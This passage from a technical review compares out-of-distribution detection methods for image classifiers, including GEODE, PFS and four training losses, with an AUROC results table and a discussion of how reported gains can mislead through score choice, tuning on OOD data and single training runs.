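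Abrahao attributes the failure of nearest neighbours to the new arrangement of features. If ID features of length $r_{\text{in}}$ have no component in the null space, and OOD features of length $r_{\text{out}}$ lie entirely inside it, the distance between any ID feature and any OOD feature is

$$d = \sqrt{r_{\text{in}}^2 + r_{\text{out}}^2}$$

The distance from OOD features to ID features no longer depends on the class, but it can still be a useful signal. If all vectors have length 1, OOD features are 1.41 from every ID feature, while two ID features 20° apart are only 0.35 from each other. A nearest-neighbour detector should therefore separate OOD from ID features easily, contrary to Abrahao's argument that a constant distance deprives the detector of the information it needs.

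An AUROC of 14.38% means that OOD images are usually closer to the training features than ID test images are. Abrahao notes that the outcome also depends on how tight the ID neighbourhoods are, but tight neighbourhoods make the low figure harder to explain. Reversing the sign of the score would give an AUROC of 85.62%. Abrahao reimplemented PFS, so a replication with the original code would help rule out an implementation error.

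CIDER's AUROC also depends on the detection score. In the same comparison, CIDER had an AUROC of 78.35% with the softmax probability, almost 10 points below standard training. Ming and colleagues designed CIDER for distance-based detection, so this result doesn't measure the method at its best, but it does show that CIDER's features don't automatically support a softmax score.

Abrahao's own method, GEODE, aims to work with every common score. It creates artificial outliers by shuffling each feature dimension across a batch of training images. If $s$ is an outlier's cosine to the nearest class mean and $r_{\text{in}}$ the average ID feature length, the loss pulls the outlier towards the length

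$$t = s^2\alpha r_{\text{in}}$$

With the default $\alpha = 0.2$, an outlier with a cosine of 0.9 gets a target of 16% of the ID length, and one with a cosine of 0.3 gets 2%. On CIFAR-10, another term discourages short ID features.

With the energy score, GEODE had a near-OOD AUROC of 92.30% (standard deviation 0.34 points over three runs), compared with 87.58% for standard training. With nearest neighbours, it had 89.04%, slightly below standard training with the same score. Its AUROC ranged from 89.0% to 92.3% over seven scores. GEODE's performance therefore varies much less between scores than that of PFS, but it still improves detection with logit scores while slightly worsening it with a distance score.

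### Four losses, each with its own score

Genç and colleagues compared four general-purpose losses on a ResNet-18, repeating each training run five times. Cross-entropy was the standard loss. The prototype loss uses squared distances to class prototypes, like CASE, and adds a penalty on the distance from each feature vector to its own prototype. The triplet loss compares an image $x$ with an image $x^+$ of the same class and an image $x^-$ of another class:

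$$L = \max\bigl(0,\;\|z(x)-z(x^+)\|^2 - \|z(x)-z(x^-)\|^2 + 1\bigr)$$

It applies a margin of 1 to squared distances rather than angles. The average-precision loss trains the network to rank the members of each class above all other images. None of the four losses has an angular margin.

The detection score depended on the loss. Triplet networks used the distance to the nearest training image. The others used either the maximum softmax probability or the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when no class stands out. The table gives means and standard deviations in percent:

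| ID set | Loss | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 94.95 ± 0.25 | 88.23 ± 0.42 | 90.98 ± 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Prototype | 95.06 ± 0.14 | 87.87 ± 0.37 | 91.28 ± 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Triplet | 93.56 ± 0.18 | 88.85 ± 0.20 | 92.25 ± 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average precision | 94.93 ± 0.20 | 88.80 ± 0.19 | 92.34 ± 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.10 ± 0.28 | 80.94 ± 0.24 | 80.46 ± 0.75 |
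| CIFAR-100 | Prototype | 78.18 ± 0.54 | 79.95 ± 0.33 | 79.85 ± 1.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | Triplet | 69.00 ± 0.30 | 76.95 ± 0.27 | 80.50 ± 1.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average precision | 77.21 ± 0.46 | 79.32 ± 0.27 | 77.68 ± 1.15 |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.66 ± 0.22 | 83.54 ± 0.19 | 91.16 ± 0.25 |
| ImageNet-200 | Prototype | 86.07 ± 0.34 | 80.78 ± 0.17 | 89.73 ± 0.23 |
| ImageNet-200 | Triplet | 68.12 ± 0.22 | 74.44 ± 0.14 | 84.70 ± 0.23 |
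| ImageNet-200 | Average precision | 86.71 ± 0.30 | 82.47 ± 0.20 | 90.54 ± 0.28 |

Genç and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy is the most consistent choice, which is true across the three ID sets, although on CIFAR-10 it came third on near-OOD images and last on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, it had the best near-OOD result. The triplet loss led on far-OOD images by 0.04 points, which is negligible when individual runs vary by about one point. On ImageNet-200, cross-entropy had the best results on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

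The prototype loss pulls each class together but beat cross-entropy only on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, by 0.3 points. This is evidence against a simple link between favouring compactness and better detection, but it is limited because Genç and colleagues chose the weight of the extra distance penalty by ID accuracy (0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for the other two sets). A stronger penalty might have improved detection but lowered accuracy. They also didn't measure how compact the classes became.

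The scores also make the triplet result on CIFAR-10 hard to interpret. The triplet loss has the highest near-OOD AUROC of the four, 88.85% with a nearest-neighbour score. But in Abrahao's comparison, a standard network reached 90.64% on the same two OOD sets, also with a nearest-neighbour score. That network trained for 200 epochs instead of 100, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the triplet loss's small advantage over cross-entropy may still come from the score rather than the loss. Genç and colleagues acknowledge that they compare pairs of losses and scores and do not isolate the effect of the loss.

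### The best detector changes with the features and the shift

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier studied which of 22 scores work best as the network and the OOD images change. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer, using five random seeds for each combination of architecture and training method. The ID sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They divided the OOD sets into near, middle and far groups with their CLIP-based method.

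For each condition, the study ranked the scores and identified the groups that a statistical test couldn't distinguish from the best. Its main measures plot the risk of a wrong answer against the share of inputs accepted, so the results are not directly comparable with AUROC. The study compared OOD images only with correctly classified ID images, to avoid rewarding a score for finding ordinary classification errors.

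On VGG-13, energy and the largest logit were most consistently the best scores for near-OOD images. For the middle group, the best scores were energy, fDBD and the cosine score of Nguyen and colleagues, which compares a feature vector with the class means. For the far group, they were the cosine score, fDBD and NNGuide, which combines energy with nearest neighbours. Scores that measure direction or distance thus became more competitive as the images became less similar to the training data.

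The vision transformer did not follow this pattern. Its best scores for near-OOD data varied with the ID set. In the middle group, the best score usually measured how poorly a simplified model of the ID features reconstructs a new feature vector. ViM and related scores led in the far group. A two-way division merges the middle and far groups, which makes these differences hard to see. For a transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight scores tied for first in the merged group. With three groups, one reconstruction score led in the middle group, and ViM and another residual-based score led in the far group.

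Claros Olivares and Brockmeier link the rankings to neural collapse, in which each class's features shrink to a point aligned with the classifier's weights. They measured collapse with eight metrics computed from the training features and weights. One metric, the mismatch between class means and weights, was 0.03–0.13 for VGG-13 and 0.85–1.27 for the transformer. Networks with similar metrics had similar rankings of scores, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70. Scores based on class means or decision boundaries did relatively well in more collapsed networks.

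This supports the idea that compact, well-aligned classes suit scores that measure direction. But it concerns how scores rank within a network, and a score can rank higher without detecting more OOD images. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier cite an experiment that addresses detection performance more directly, in which Harun and colleagues controlled the degree of collapse during training and report that more collapse helps detection.

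The eight measurements can also help choose a detector without OOD data. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier trained a simple model on the VGG-13 results and used it to shortlist scores for ResNet-18 networks. The gap between the best shortlisted score and the best of all 22 was 55–80% smaller than the gap left by using the strongest single score everywhere.

Part of the improvement comes from comparing a shortlist of about eight scores with a single score, because the calculation uses whichever shortlisted score did best on the OOD images. Against random shortlists of the same size, a fairer comparison, the reduction was about 36% for the near and middle groups and 65% for the far group. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as the model's own.

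### How a reported gain can mislead

OOD images can influence a result before the final test if they are used to choose or tune a detector. Genç and colleagues chose between the softmax probability and entropy using validation images from TinyImageNet for the CIFAR networks and from OpenImage-O for ImageNet-200. Both sources also supply test images, but not the same ones, and choosing between two similar scores probably has little effect. Krumpl and colleagues searched much more widely for some detectors. They considered 42 combinations of settings for GEN, a score related to entropy, whereas the maximum softmax probability has no settings to tune. Developers would not have such validation images when tuning a detector for actual use, a problem that also applies to ODIN's settings.

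Training on outliers increases this risk. Abrahao trained CIFAR-10 networks on outliers from TIN-597, which is similar to TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. AUROC with the softmax probability rose from 88.03% to 94.14%. In a standard network, these outliers had an average cosine of 0.714 to the nearest class mean, and the near-OOD test images had 0.719. Their average feature lengths were also almost equal, at 0.833 and 0.836 of the length of ID features. Abrahao concludes that the outliers work by refining the boundary around the known classes. The close match may also reflect similar image sources, in which case the gain would be smaller for other kinds of OOD input. Abrahao identifies such a shortcut in the gains that earlier work reports for CIFAR-100.

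Averaging over many easy test sets can reverse the ranking of two losses. On CIFAR-100, the average-precision loss of Genç and colleagues beat the triplet loss by 2.4 points of AUROC on near-OOD images. OpenOOD has two near-OOD and four far-OOD sets for this benchmark, so far-OOD images get twice the weight in a plain average over all six. That average is 79.3% for the triplet loss and 78.2% for the average-precision loss. Choosing by it would give the worse loss for detecting new classes that resemble the known ones.

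A gain from a single training run can be due to chance. For the prototype loss on CIFAR-100, far-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 1.42 points between runs. The difference between two runs of the same method would have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so a two-point gain from one run of each method is weak evidence. Even on the more stable near-OOD sets, small gains need many runs to confirm. Abrahao reports that GEODE beat standard training on CIFAR-100 after 400 epochs by 0.16 points with the softmax probability, 0.22 with energy and 0.06 with nearest neighbours. These gains are all smaller than the 0.24 points by which Genç and colleagues' near-OOD results for cross-entropy varied between runs.

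GEODE trained for 400 epochs, while most of the other methods in Abrahao's CIFAR-100 table trained for OpenOOD's default of 100. Comparing GEODE with a standard network that also trained for 400 epochs keeps readers from mistaking the benefit of extra training for a benefit of the new loss.

Finally, researchers can choose the detection score that suits their loss. In Abrahao's results for CIFAR-10, LogitNorm has a near-OOD AUROC of 91.04% with energy and 89.68% with nearest neighbours, while standard training has 87.58% and 90.64%. LogitNorm therefore gains 3.5 points if both networks use energy, gains 0.4 points if each uses the better of its two scores, and loses 1.0 point if both use nearest neighbours. A paper that reports only energy would present the largest gain, even though a user could get nearly the same performance from the standard network by switching to nearest neighbours.
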